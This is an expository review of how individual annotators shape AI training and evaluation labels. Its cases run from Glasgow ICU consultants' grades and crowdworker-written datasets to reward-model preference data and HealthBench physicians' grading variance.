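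A vote normally cancels out random errors, but it leaves shared biases in place and can hide differences that are not errors. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts testing mental health chatbots disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. If some of the Glasgow consultants give an A to any patient who could go to a ward and others keep it for patients who need almost no support, the majority grade may not consistently represent either standard.

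A vote among annotators also misses any error that most of them overlook. When Cecil and Freedman compared the first annotators' verdicts with those of the medical experts, they found that in 70% of the comparisons the annotator had accepted a passage that the expert judged wrong. The passages had been chosen because something looked suspicious, so the rate for ordinary text would be lower.

Sylolypavan and colleagues propose filtering the experts before they vote. All experts label the same cases, a developer trains a model on each expert's labels and measures how learnable those labels are, and only experts above a chosen threshold vote. They reason that an expert who applies rules inconsistently will be hard for a model to imitate and add noise to the consensus.

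With a threshold of about 0.7, the filter kept C2, C4 and C8. The model trained on their majority grades scored 0.438, compared with 0.254 for the model trained on the majority grades of all eleven consultants. It also scored higher than every individual consultant's model except C2's.

### Testing the filter

The improvement is large, but the filter is less convincing because it discarded eight of the eleven consultants and kept the three whose models correctly identified the most discharges. The discarded consultants included C9 and C10, whose models correctly identified the most deaths. The filter therefore narrowed annotator coverage towards lenient grading.

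This may not be a coincidence. The three consultants gave an A to between 40% and 55% of their patients, and someone who uses one grade very often is easier to predict. A consultant who gave all 60 patients an A would have a perfect learnability of 1 and pass any filter. The resulting model would recognise no deaths, yet it would score 0.5 in Bern, higher than the filtered vote.

C2's model alone scored 0.501, so adding C4 and C8 made the result worse. Nobody could have picked C2 in advance on learnability, because C8 ranked higher, but the filtered vote may still owe most of its success to C2. When the researchers repeated the single-snapshot test with decision trees, the filtered vote recognised 287 discharges and 127 deaths, the same numbers as C2's own model. The full vote recognised 71 discharges and 131 deaths, so the filtered vote did better in that test only because it recognised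 more discharges.

The five-hour test shows how much the result depends on the assumed link between grades and outcomes. These are the total numbers of correct answers for 1,064 patients:

| Source of the labels | Strict cut-off | Generous cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 367 | 485 |
| C8 (most learnable) | 296 | 452 |
| C11 (least learnable) | 163 | 551 |
| Full vote | 187 | 473 |
| Filtered vote | 374 | 480 |

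Under the strict cut-off, the filtered vote did best, seven patients ahead of C2's model. Under the generous cut-off, it was only seven patients ahead of the full vote and behind eight of the eleven consultants' models. C11's model, which the filter would have excluded first, did best. The generous cut-off is arguably closer to practice, since it doesn't require a patient to be rated A every hour before leaving. It also gave every consultant's model a higher score.

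The threshold is fragile. A learnability of 0.700 means that the model reproduced 42 of C4's 60 grades, while C10's model reproduced 39. C4 kept a vote and C10 lost one because of a difference of three patients, and a different random sample of 60 could easily have reversed their positions.

The paper's two main conclusions are also in tension. Sylolypavan and colleagues reject the super expert because learnability only weakly predicted performance in Bern, yet their filter works only to the extent that learnability predicts performance. A weak correlation could make a filter somewhat useful, but it is a poor reason to discard most of the experts.

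### Consistency and correctness

Even a reliable measure of learnability would show only that an expert is predictable. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, for example, three people rated patients' photographs to judge whether the patients were ready for a bowel examination. A graduate student matched the majority label most closely, disagreeing with the other two in only 5.4% of the cases decided by majority. This was probably because the student kept to the written criteria while the experienced clinicians relied more on overall impressions. According to the study, the result should not be taken to mean that the student was the better judge.

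Low learnability is just as ambiguous. A consultant's labels may be hard to learn because the consultant is careless, or because the consultant notices that a blood pressure of 70 means something different in a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline. A model would need many examples to learn such combinations, and 60 patients are too few, so the filter could remove an expert for making subtle distinctions.

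Asking experts to label some cases twice is a more direct test of carelessness. The Glasgow consultants graded each patient once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves, though it may have been often. In a survey described by Dlugos (2025), surgeons judged 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 17 of the cases, at least 10% of the answers changed. Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to include repeated cases in future work.

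They also suggest giving more weight to labels in which the expert is confident, which could indirectly bring back weighting by seniority. *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets* (2024) found that intensive care consultants were more confident in their labels than other staff, but did not establish that they were more often right. The same study proposes measuring how far each annotator's labels differ from those of a decision tree trained on the whole group's labels. That would find unusual annotators quickly, but it would also count a doctor as an outlier for being right when the others were wrong.

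This kind of filter seems most useful for deciding which consultants to talk to. If C10's labels look odd, a developer can ask C10 why, and may learn that the definition of an A was unclear. Removing the labels automatically would lose that information.

### Larger studies since 2023

No study appears to have repeated the Glasgow experiment with more intensive care consultants. The closest larger study, *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (Bravo, Frias and colleagues, 2025), concerns stomach examinations. The researchers had four doctors in Bogotá, two final-year trainees and two qualified gastroenterologists, label 8,834 images by the part of the stomach they showed. They trained one model on each doctor's labels, using 6,165 images.

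The choice of doctor made little difference. The four models scored between 82.9 and 84.8 out of 100 on F1 averaged over the 23 labels. Naming a part of the stomach probably leaves less room for judgment than grading how ill someone is, and the models had about a hundred times as many examples. But the test used only the 803 images on which all four doctors agreed, so it excluded the cases where the choice of doctor would matter most.

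Bravo and colleagues also tried keeping all the experts and dropping the cases on which they disagreed. Training on the images where the two trainees agreed raised the score to 87.1, although it left only 4,244 images. Training on the images where the two gastroenterologists agreed gave 85.7, which is further evidence against relying on seniority. A test of undisputed images favours a model trained on undisputed images, so some of this gain might disappear in ordinary use.

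A model does not always agree most with the experts who labeled its training data. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, two groups of graders judged 200 eye scans and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65. The model agreed with them at 0.57 and 0.56, so it was no closer to the group that had supplied its training labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that, in another dataset, the ratings depended only slightly on which physician gave them.

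More information may also help intensive care doctors to agree. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked five senior physicians to assess half-hour periods from 94 intensive care stays, with at least two of them judging each period. They could see the patient's whole stay, including what happened after the period in question, whereas the Glasgow consultants had only six numbers from a single moment. Agreement ranged from 0.826 on which actions to recommend to 0.985 on whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with Glasgow's 0.383, but seeing the full record probably did help the physicians agree.

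Shen and colleagues kept only the labels on which the physicians agreed. This removed 1% of the labels for the patient's condition but 13% of the warnings about actions that could cause harm. After checking a language model against the physicians' consensus, they used it to label 11,862 periods in the same way. Tests on this data therefore include relatively few of the questions on which five senior physicians disagreed, some of which were about what might hurt the patient.

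## Language datasets written or rated by a few prolific workers

Developers of language models often pay online workers, known as crowdworkers, to write questions or compare a chatbot's answers. Many are not experts in the subject, but some of their datasets record who wrote each example. Those datasets are useful for testing how much a model depends on individual annotators, because they contain thousands of examples instead of the 60 in Glasgow.

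### Three tests of dependence on the writer

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, report that dataset builders at the time commonly recruited and screened crowdworkers, then had a small group of good ones write most of the examples. This kept the quality up but filled the dataset with a few people's phrasing.

The study covers three datasets. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that was close to the best available, on each dataset, then trained it again with the writer's identifier attached to every example.

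| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the top five | Accuracy | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

An identifier contains no information about science or everyday life, so it can help only if the writers have habits that give away the answer. The gain for CommonsenseQA is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant.

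A model might not need the identifier if it can recognise the writer from the text. To test whether it can, Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writer of each example if they were one of the five most productive, and to label all other examples "other". On CommonsenseQA, BERT identified these five with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, its F1 score was 0.8 for the most productive writer, who had produced 24% of the dataset. On MNLI, where the work was spread more widely, the scores were below 0.5.

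The third test measured whether the model could handle questions from people whose work was not in its training data, which required dividing the data differently.

### Keeping each annotator on one side of the split

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. If a few people wrote most of the examples, their work will be in both the training set and the test set.

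Suppose a worker writes questions with five options and makes the correct one the longest 60% of the time. A model trained on her questions can learn to pick the longest option. It would score 60% on her questions in the test set without using the subject matter at all. On questions from someone without this habit, it would score 20%, the same as guessing. Splitting the questions randomly into training and test sets would not reveal this, because both sets would have the same writers.

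An *annotator-disjoint split* puts all of a person's examples in either the training set or the test set. Geva and colleagues recommend this for any dataset whose annotators write free text. They tested it by holding out five groups of five less productive writers from each dataset and comparing each result with a random split of the same size. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. It fell for two groups in CommonsenseQA and three in MNLI.

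Some of these test sets were tiny. The smallest OpenBookQA group had written only about 44 questions, and the CommonsenseQA results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

A model may also score low on a new writer's questions because the questions are hard. To test this, the researchers held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's questions into the training set in place of the same number of other examples. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be unlikely if the questions were simply hard. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, possibly because the dataset is much larger and its examples are less concentrated among a few writers.

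### Answering questions about a video without watching it

TVQA is a dataset of 152,545 multiple-choice questions about clips from six television series. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) gave a language model the questions and the five options but no video or subtitles. It chose correctly 48.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only the options, it still scored 46.6%.

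To see whether the model was relying on the writers' habits, the researchers took the ten most productive annotators, trained the model on questions from nine of them at a time, and tested it on questions from the tenth. The model had scored 50.6% when all ten annotators appeared in both the training and test sets. Its accuracy was 1.7 to 20.6 points lower for nine of the ten held-out annotators, and 23.2 points higher for the other, labelled w118.

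These figures compare one annotator's questions with the average for all ten, so they mix unfamiliarity with difficulty. Yang and colleagues also trained models on single annotators, and published enough figures to compare four annotators with themselves:

| Annotator tested | Trained on the same annotator | Trained on the other nine | Change from the 50.6% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | +23.2 points |
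| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −1.7 points |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −20.1 points |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | −20.6 points |

The two largest drops seem to have little to do with familiarity. The model could hardly guess w24's and w313's answers even after training on their own questions. But accuracy on questions by w118, the supposed exception, was 16 points lower when the model had not seen that person's work. This comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size, but it suggests that counting how many re-splits lower the score is a poor measure of annotator bias, and that testing the same person's questions with and without that person in the training set is better.

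### Shortcuts by workers and patterns in their instructions

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 crowdworkers to write hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and collected 1,225 questions. They recorded each worker's time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage or always entering the correct option first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong.

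The researchers then trained models on questions from the third of workers who took the most shortcuts, and tested them on everyone else's questions. When workers were ranked by a combined measure of shortcuts, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Accuracy was lower for six of the seven measures. Part of the gap may arise because the test questions came from more careful workers and were therefore harder.

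For the random groups, models trained on some workers' questions and tested on others' averaged 87.5% over the seven comparisons, the same as models trained and tested on a mixture of everyone's. The researchers had asked each worker to write no more than about 32 questions. Limiting each person's contribution may have prevented most of the problem found in OpenBookQA, although no one tested the limit directly.

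Annotators can also share a habit because they read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language datasets and the example questions shown to workers. On average, 73% of the examples followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions workers wrote. In a dataset about how long events last, every example began with "how long", as did 88% of the resulting test questions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without giving examples, the pattern was much rarer.

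An annotator-disjoint split cannot detect bias that comes from the instructions, because the held-out workers have read the same ones. It also cannot detect bias shared by experts who trained at the same hospital or follow the same manual.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Chatbot developers also need people's judgements of whole answers. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, so developers show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of many chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

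A *reward model* turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores 1.4 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 80%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The raters' preferences affect answers to millions of requests that none of them saw.

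The scores can reflect disagreement among raters. If six of ten raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is 0.41, and if nine do, it is 2.20. But developers often reduce the votes to a majority label before training, so both pairs enter the data simply as a win for A.

### Twenty workers at Anthropic and forty at OpenAI

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chatbot. It invited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. It checked these prolific workers and kept the good ones for the rest of the project. The 80% describes that stage, not necessarily the final dataset, which also includes work from a second platform. (Mechanical Turk as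 a whole happened to supply about 80% of the final data as well.)

Anthropic selected these people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not the quality of their choices, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. When researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If both sides picked each answer about equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.26.

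The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the workers did. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's finding that a model mostly does not learn random errors. The reward model would still have learned the errors that the workers shared. For instance, Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred answers with broken web links. They had told the workers to reward honesty but had not expected them to check many facts.

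OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a test in which OpenAI researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by contractors left out of training and 72.4% of choices by those included.

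A loss of 2.8 points is much smaller than the 12 to 23 points for OpenBookQA. One likely reason is that these contractors chose between answers written by a model, so they had fewer chances to leave their own phrasing in the data. The result is good evidence that the reward model had not merely memorised individual tastes, but weaker evidence that it reflected what the public wants, because OpenAI had picked all 40 contractors with the same screening test. Other contractors who had not taken the test also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, but they came from the same suppliers.

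### Contested answers that look settled

People often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where each pair had four raters, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where each had three to five. The most common cause was length. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Other common causes were formatting and requests that could reasonably mean two things. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements the researchers examined in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

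The researchers then checked whether reward models gave two answers closer scores when raters disagreed about which was better. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one. The gap was nearly as large, at 1.34 points, when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, but only 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

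A second check used the size of the gap to pick out the contested pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 in eight tests. Training on every vote instead of the majority vote did not help. It made one of the models less decisive in general, but not particularly on the contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, so that an answer some people love and others hate gets a wide range. The best of these scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is an improvement, but such a model would still miss many disagreements. It also needs several votes on each pair to learn from, because a pair rated by only one prolific worker has no disagreement on record.

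### Raters who contradict themselves

A single rater's choices may not be stable either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the ratings each person gave to the same or very similar material in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

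The inconsistency in PluriHarms was partly systematic, since the less consistent raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

This does not show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, just as a Glasgow consultant who gave every patient an A would have had perfect learnability. The filter may have favoured strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also note that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed to check for inconsistency.

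Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest one way momentary errors could become systematic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Raters who spend weeks under stress or reading distressing material might begin to prefer, say, more comforting answers, and raters who work under the same conditions could shift in the same direction. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of any such effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate harmful content rather than those who compare chatbot answers.

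### Why a small pool can look better

Spreading the work across more annotators can make an ordinary reward model worse. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, trained reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons of simulated robots that walk, run and hop. They kept the total number of comparisons fixed and drew them from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. All three methods that learn a single reward did worse as the number of annotators grew.

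The researchers' own system combines four scoring components, with weights that depend on the movement it is judging. Its score stayed nearly flat as the pool grew from 10 annotators to 100, while the best single-reward method, which was about equal to it at 10, fell by roughly seven points. With 100 annotators, the researchers' system led by 84.3 to 77.4 on a standard scale of robot performance. The exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text and its results table give different winners for one of the other tasks.

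These robots could be judged independently of the annotators, by how well they moved in the simulator. By that measure, a single-reward model did better with ten fairly consistent annotators than with a hundred who used different criteria. Chatbots usually have no such independent measure, so developers often test a reward model on further choices by the same raters.

Suppose 60% of users prefer long answers to a certain kind of question, but the four workers who supply most of the ratings all prefer short ones:

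| Raters used for training and testing | Best possible test score | Users who get the length they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers who all prefer short answers | 100% | 40% |
| 100 workers who resemble the users | 60% | 60% |

The chatbot trained on the small pool's ratings scores better on the test but serves fewer users. Training on some of the four workers and testing on the others would not reveal this, because all four share the same taste. The test raters have to come from the wider group of people who will use the chatbot.

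A large pool does not fully solve the problem either. With a single score, the chatbot will give everyone long answers, and the other 40% of users will get longer answers than they want. To serve both groups, the chatbot would have to ask users which length they want, or the developer would have to train it in a way that keeps the two groups' preferences separate.

### What carries over to experts

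Developers now also hire specialists to label training data. Short-course slides from AAPOR (2026), the American association of survey researchers, list doctors, lawyers and linguists among the labellers, and describe such experts as high-quality but expensive and scarce. This scarcity probably encourages developers to get many labels from each expert, which would leave a few people responsible for a larger share of the labels.

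It is unclear how concentrated this work is today. The 2022 papers from Anthropic and OpenAI gave approximate numbers of workers, but none of the later studies establishes how many experts rate answers for current chatbots or what share of the ratings comes from the busiest experts. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis do not reliably include rater identifiers, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had seen earlier. Without identifiers, outside researchers cannot split the data so that no rater appears in both the training and test sets.

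Experts should be better than crowdworkers at noticing false statements, at least if they have time to check. They may still have recognisable habits when they write cases or model answers, and their tastes in length and format may differ as much as anyone's. It is less clear whether their ratings are more stable. A cardiologist probably has a firmer opinion about a heart drug than a crowdworker does, but not necessarily about which of two correct explanations is more helpful.

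Developers can use annotator-disjoint splits with any expert records that include names. In the invented repair archive, an adviser trained on the careful pair's 200 records would always answer A. It would be right on 29 of the 80 records from the other eight technicians, or 36%, whereas a random split of the whole archive would give an accuracy of about 67.5%. The developer would see that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the technicians' habits or the faults they were sent to repair.

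The test may also give a reassuring result, as it probably would for the physicians who graded chatbot answers in HealthBench, where it mattered little which doctor did the grading. But the test requires at least two annotators, and preferably many more, and Watson for Oncology had only one for some types of cancer.

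## HealthBench: a case where the individual doctor mattered little

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, along with criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging the model's next reply. The physicians' labels are for testing models rather than training them, but they can still shape the advice people get, because a developer may use the scores to decide which version of a model to release. Pairs of physicians also graded many of the same replies, so researchers can measure how much a label depended on who gave it.

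### How a reply gets its score

A language model generated most of the conversations in HealthBench. According to *Medmarks* (2026), OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism before physicians wrote criteria for each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply earning 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another of a reply losing 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

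The score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria the reply meets / sum of the positive points available.

If a conversation has three positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 8 points and one penalty of −8, a reply that meets only the first two criteria earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%. If it also makes the penalized error, its score falls to 20%.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To check its grading, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts for only 34 *consensus criteria*. Several physicians had validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviours such as recognising an emergency. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met").

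### Splitting the variance

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas published *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, which analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Of these cases, 94% had exactly two graders.

Graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, no better than the 0.383 among the Glasgow consultants. But we cannot tell from low agreement alone whether some physicians were stricter than others or whether they reacted differently to particular replies.

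To find out, the researchers counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and treated each label as a sum:

label = overall average + grader's leniency + ease of the criterion + remainder.

For example, a grader who is 7 percentage points more lenient than average might apply a criterion that replies meet 20 points less often than average. With an overall average of 76%, the expected value is 0.76 + 0.07 − 0.20 = 0.63. If she marks the criterion as met, the label is 1 and the remainder is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

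Fitting this model to all the labels gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each part:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's leniency | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Ease of the criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as pattern noise plus momentary noise, but it must also include differences between replies, because the model has no term for the individual reply. If one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another does not, the difference between their labels adds to the remainder even if all physicians would agree on how to grade each reply.

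The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When two people label the same case, the variance between them is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. Differences in leniency (level bias) contribute 0.0043 of this, or about 4%, and pattern noise and momentary noise account for the other 96%. At least a quarter of the remainder therefore reflects real differences between replies. In a more direct test, removing the votes of seven unusual graders also had little effect, lowering the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

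### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or unclear wording, as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. *Irreducible* uncertainty means medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
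|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. They were 0.280 / 0.720 = 0.39 for conversations with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 for those with none, so missing context more than doubled the odds. Irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect, but the margin of error (0.82 to 1.25) doesn't rule out a modest one.

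Two physicians who both know that the evidence is unsettled can easily agree on whether a reply admits it, but if the user has left out something important, each may imagine a different patient. Developers could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller scenarios, but probably not much, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The analysis also compared different conversations, so a stronger test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and have physicians grade new replies.

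### What 2.4% means in practice

A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.0043, or 6.6 percentage points. If leniency follows a bell curve, about two thirds of physicians grading the same cases would have pass rates within 6.6 points of the average, and two picked at random would typically differ by about 7 points. That difference is enough to matter if one physician grades all of one model's replies and another grades all of a competitor's. For the average of ten physicians, the standard deviation falls to 6.6 / √10 = 2.1 points.

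Whether leniency or pattern noise matters more depends on how many labels one person supplies. The table gives the standard deviation that each would cause in one grader's pass rate, assuming that pattern noise and momentary noise are independent from case to case:

| Cases labelled by one grader | From leniency | From pattern and momentary noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 points | 33 points |
| 100 | 6.6 points | 3.3 points |
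| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 1.0 point |

Pattern noise largely cancels out over many cases, but an annotator's leniency does not, so even a small bias in leniency can become the main problem when a few annotators label most of a dataset. In HealthBench, 186 physicians shared the grading, so their differences in leniency should mostly average out unless a few of them did most of the grading.

Automated grading concentrates the work again, because one model makes every judgment. In the Chinese test, GPT-5.1, as a strict judge, marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The gap is more than twice the standard deviation among HealthBench's physicians. According to *ClinConsensus*, the gap affected the models' scores more than their ranking, as expected from a grader that is strict with all of them.

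### One grader can still decide a case

The 2.4% suggests that the choice of qualified doctor matters little for an average over many cases and many graders, but it can still matter for a single case. Where two physicians disagree, a dataset with only one grader would record that grader's verdict, with no sign that the other physician would have given a different one. Even with two graders, a disputed case would be tied at one vote each.

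Some of the pattern noise may also be stable. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, the share of variance attributed to the criterion fell by half. If the half it lost reflects how individual physicians read particular criteria, the grader's identity accounts for about 10% of the variance rather than 2.4%. Physicians' pass rates on any one criterion would then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A developer who gave each criterion to a single specialist would build that person's reading into every label for that criterion.

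No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest is momentary. It could be a lot. The researchers cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

### What shared criteria do to disagreement

HealthBench's graders decided whether each reply met a written criterion, which leaves less room for personal standards than giving a general opinion of the reply. Two doctors who disagree about how cautious advice should be can still agree on whether a reply mentions the emergency department.

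The Chinese test gives this explanation some support. One group of graders was mostly junior doctors and the other mostly more senior ones, yet agreement between the groups averaged 0.772, compared with 0.681 for HealthBench's physicians on the same measure. But all the graders in both tests used criteria, so neither test can show how much the criteria helped. OpenAI also chose its physicians, who may be more alike than doctors in general.

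Shared criteria also give more influence to the people who write them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. One, about acute chest pain, was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and a criterion required the reply to give Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 replies to the Japanese translation met that criterion, but 48 of the same replies met it once it asked for Japan's number, 119. Any two physicians would have agreed that a reply with only the Japanese number did not meet the original criterion, even though the criterion was wrong for the patient.

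The Brazilian criterion was reasonable for a Brazilian user, so this example shows the risk of reusing criteria elsewhere rather than a mistake by their author. The problem was fairly common. In conversations that needed no changes, an automated grader reversed 17.7% of its verdicts on the same replies after a criterion was rewritten, compared with 7.3% when it judged an unchanged criterion again. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed these reversals.

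Some criteria make assumptions about the user's country even when the question does not mention one. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. It correctly told a user who asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public that India does not prohibit it, but lost points for leaving out American legal protections and differences between countries. It also lost points for recommending fish sold in India to a pregnant user instead of listing species common in American shops. Two of the researchers found such examples by reading the replies, but did not count how often the criteria were unfair. Some of the low scores are easier to defend, such as the one for a reply to a woman who had been crying every day since giving birth two weeks earlier and asked for medicines. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation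 as well as a doctor.

Differences between the individual physicians who wrote the criteria can also remain in them. Hisada and colleagues found a conversation in which one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another deducted 10 for it, apparently because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) had warned that relying on expert opinion could turn regional biases and individual clinicians' quirks into a standard.

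Studies of HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' real chats, differ on how serious this is. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that guidelines support about 89% of the test's clinical criteria and contradict only 28 of them. But in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a language model flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid. Both could be right, since a criterion can be medically correct and still require something that a good reply doesn't need.

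### Sixty countries, but how many doctors in each?

The physicians came from 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. They were a much broader group than the New York doctors who trained Watson for Oncology. But these totals do not show how evenly the physicians were spread. The country count would be the same if 203 of the 262 worked in one country and one worked in each of the other 59.

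The conversations are less varied than the totals suggest. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) found that 81.5% of HealthBench's questions from members of the public were in English. When Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model sort conversations by specialty, family and internal medicine made up 41%. Vascular surgery had the highest disagreement rate, at 31.8%, but this could easily be chance because there were only 44 cases. Physicians seemed to disagree just as much within their own specialty as outside it. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

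### Why experts can differ more elsewhere

Which expert gave a label can explain little of the variance even when the experts differ widely. In the hypothetical example of five obstetricians reading the same heart-rate traces, the strictest called 60% abnormal and the most lenient 30%. If the other three were evenly spaced between them, differences between the obstetricians would account for only about 5% of the variance in the labels. Most of the variance in yes-or-no labels comes from each person giving both answers, so even a twofold difference in how often people say yes accounts for little of it.

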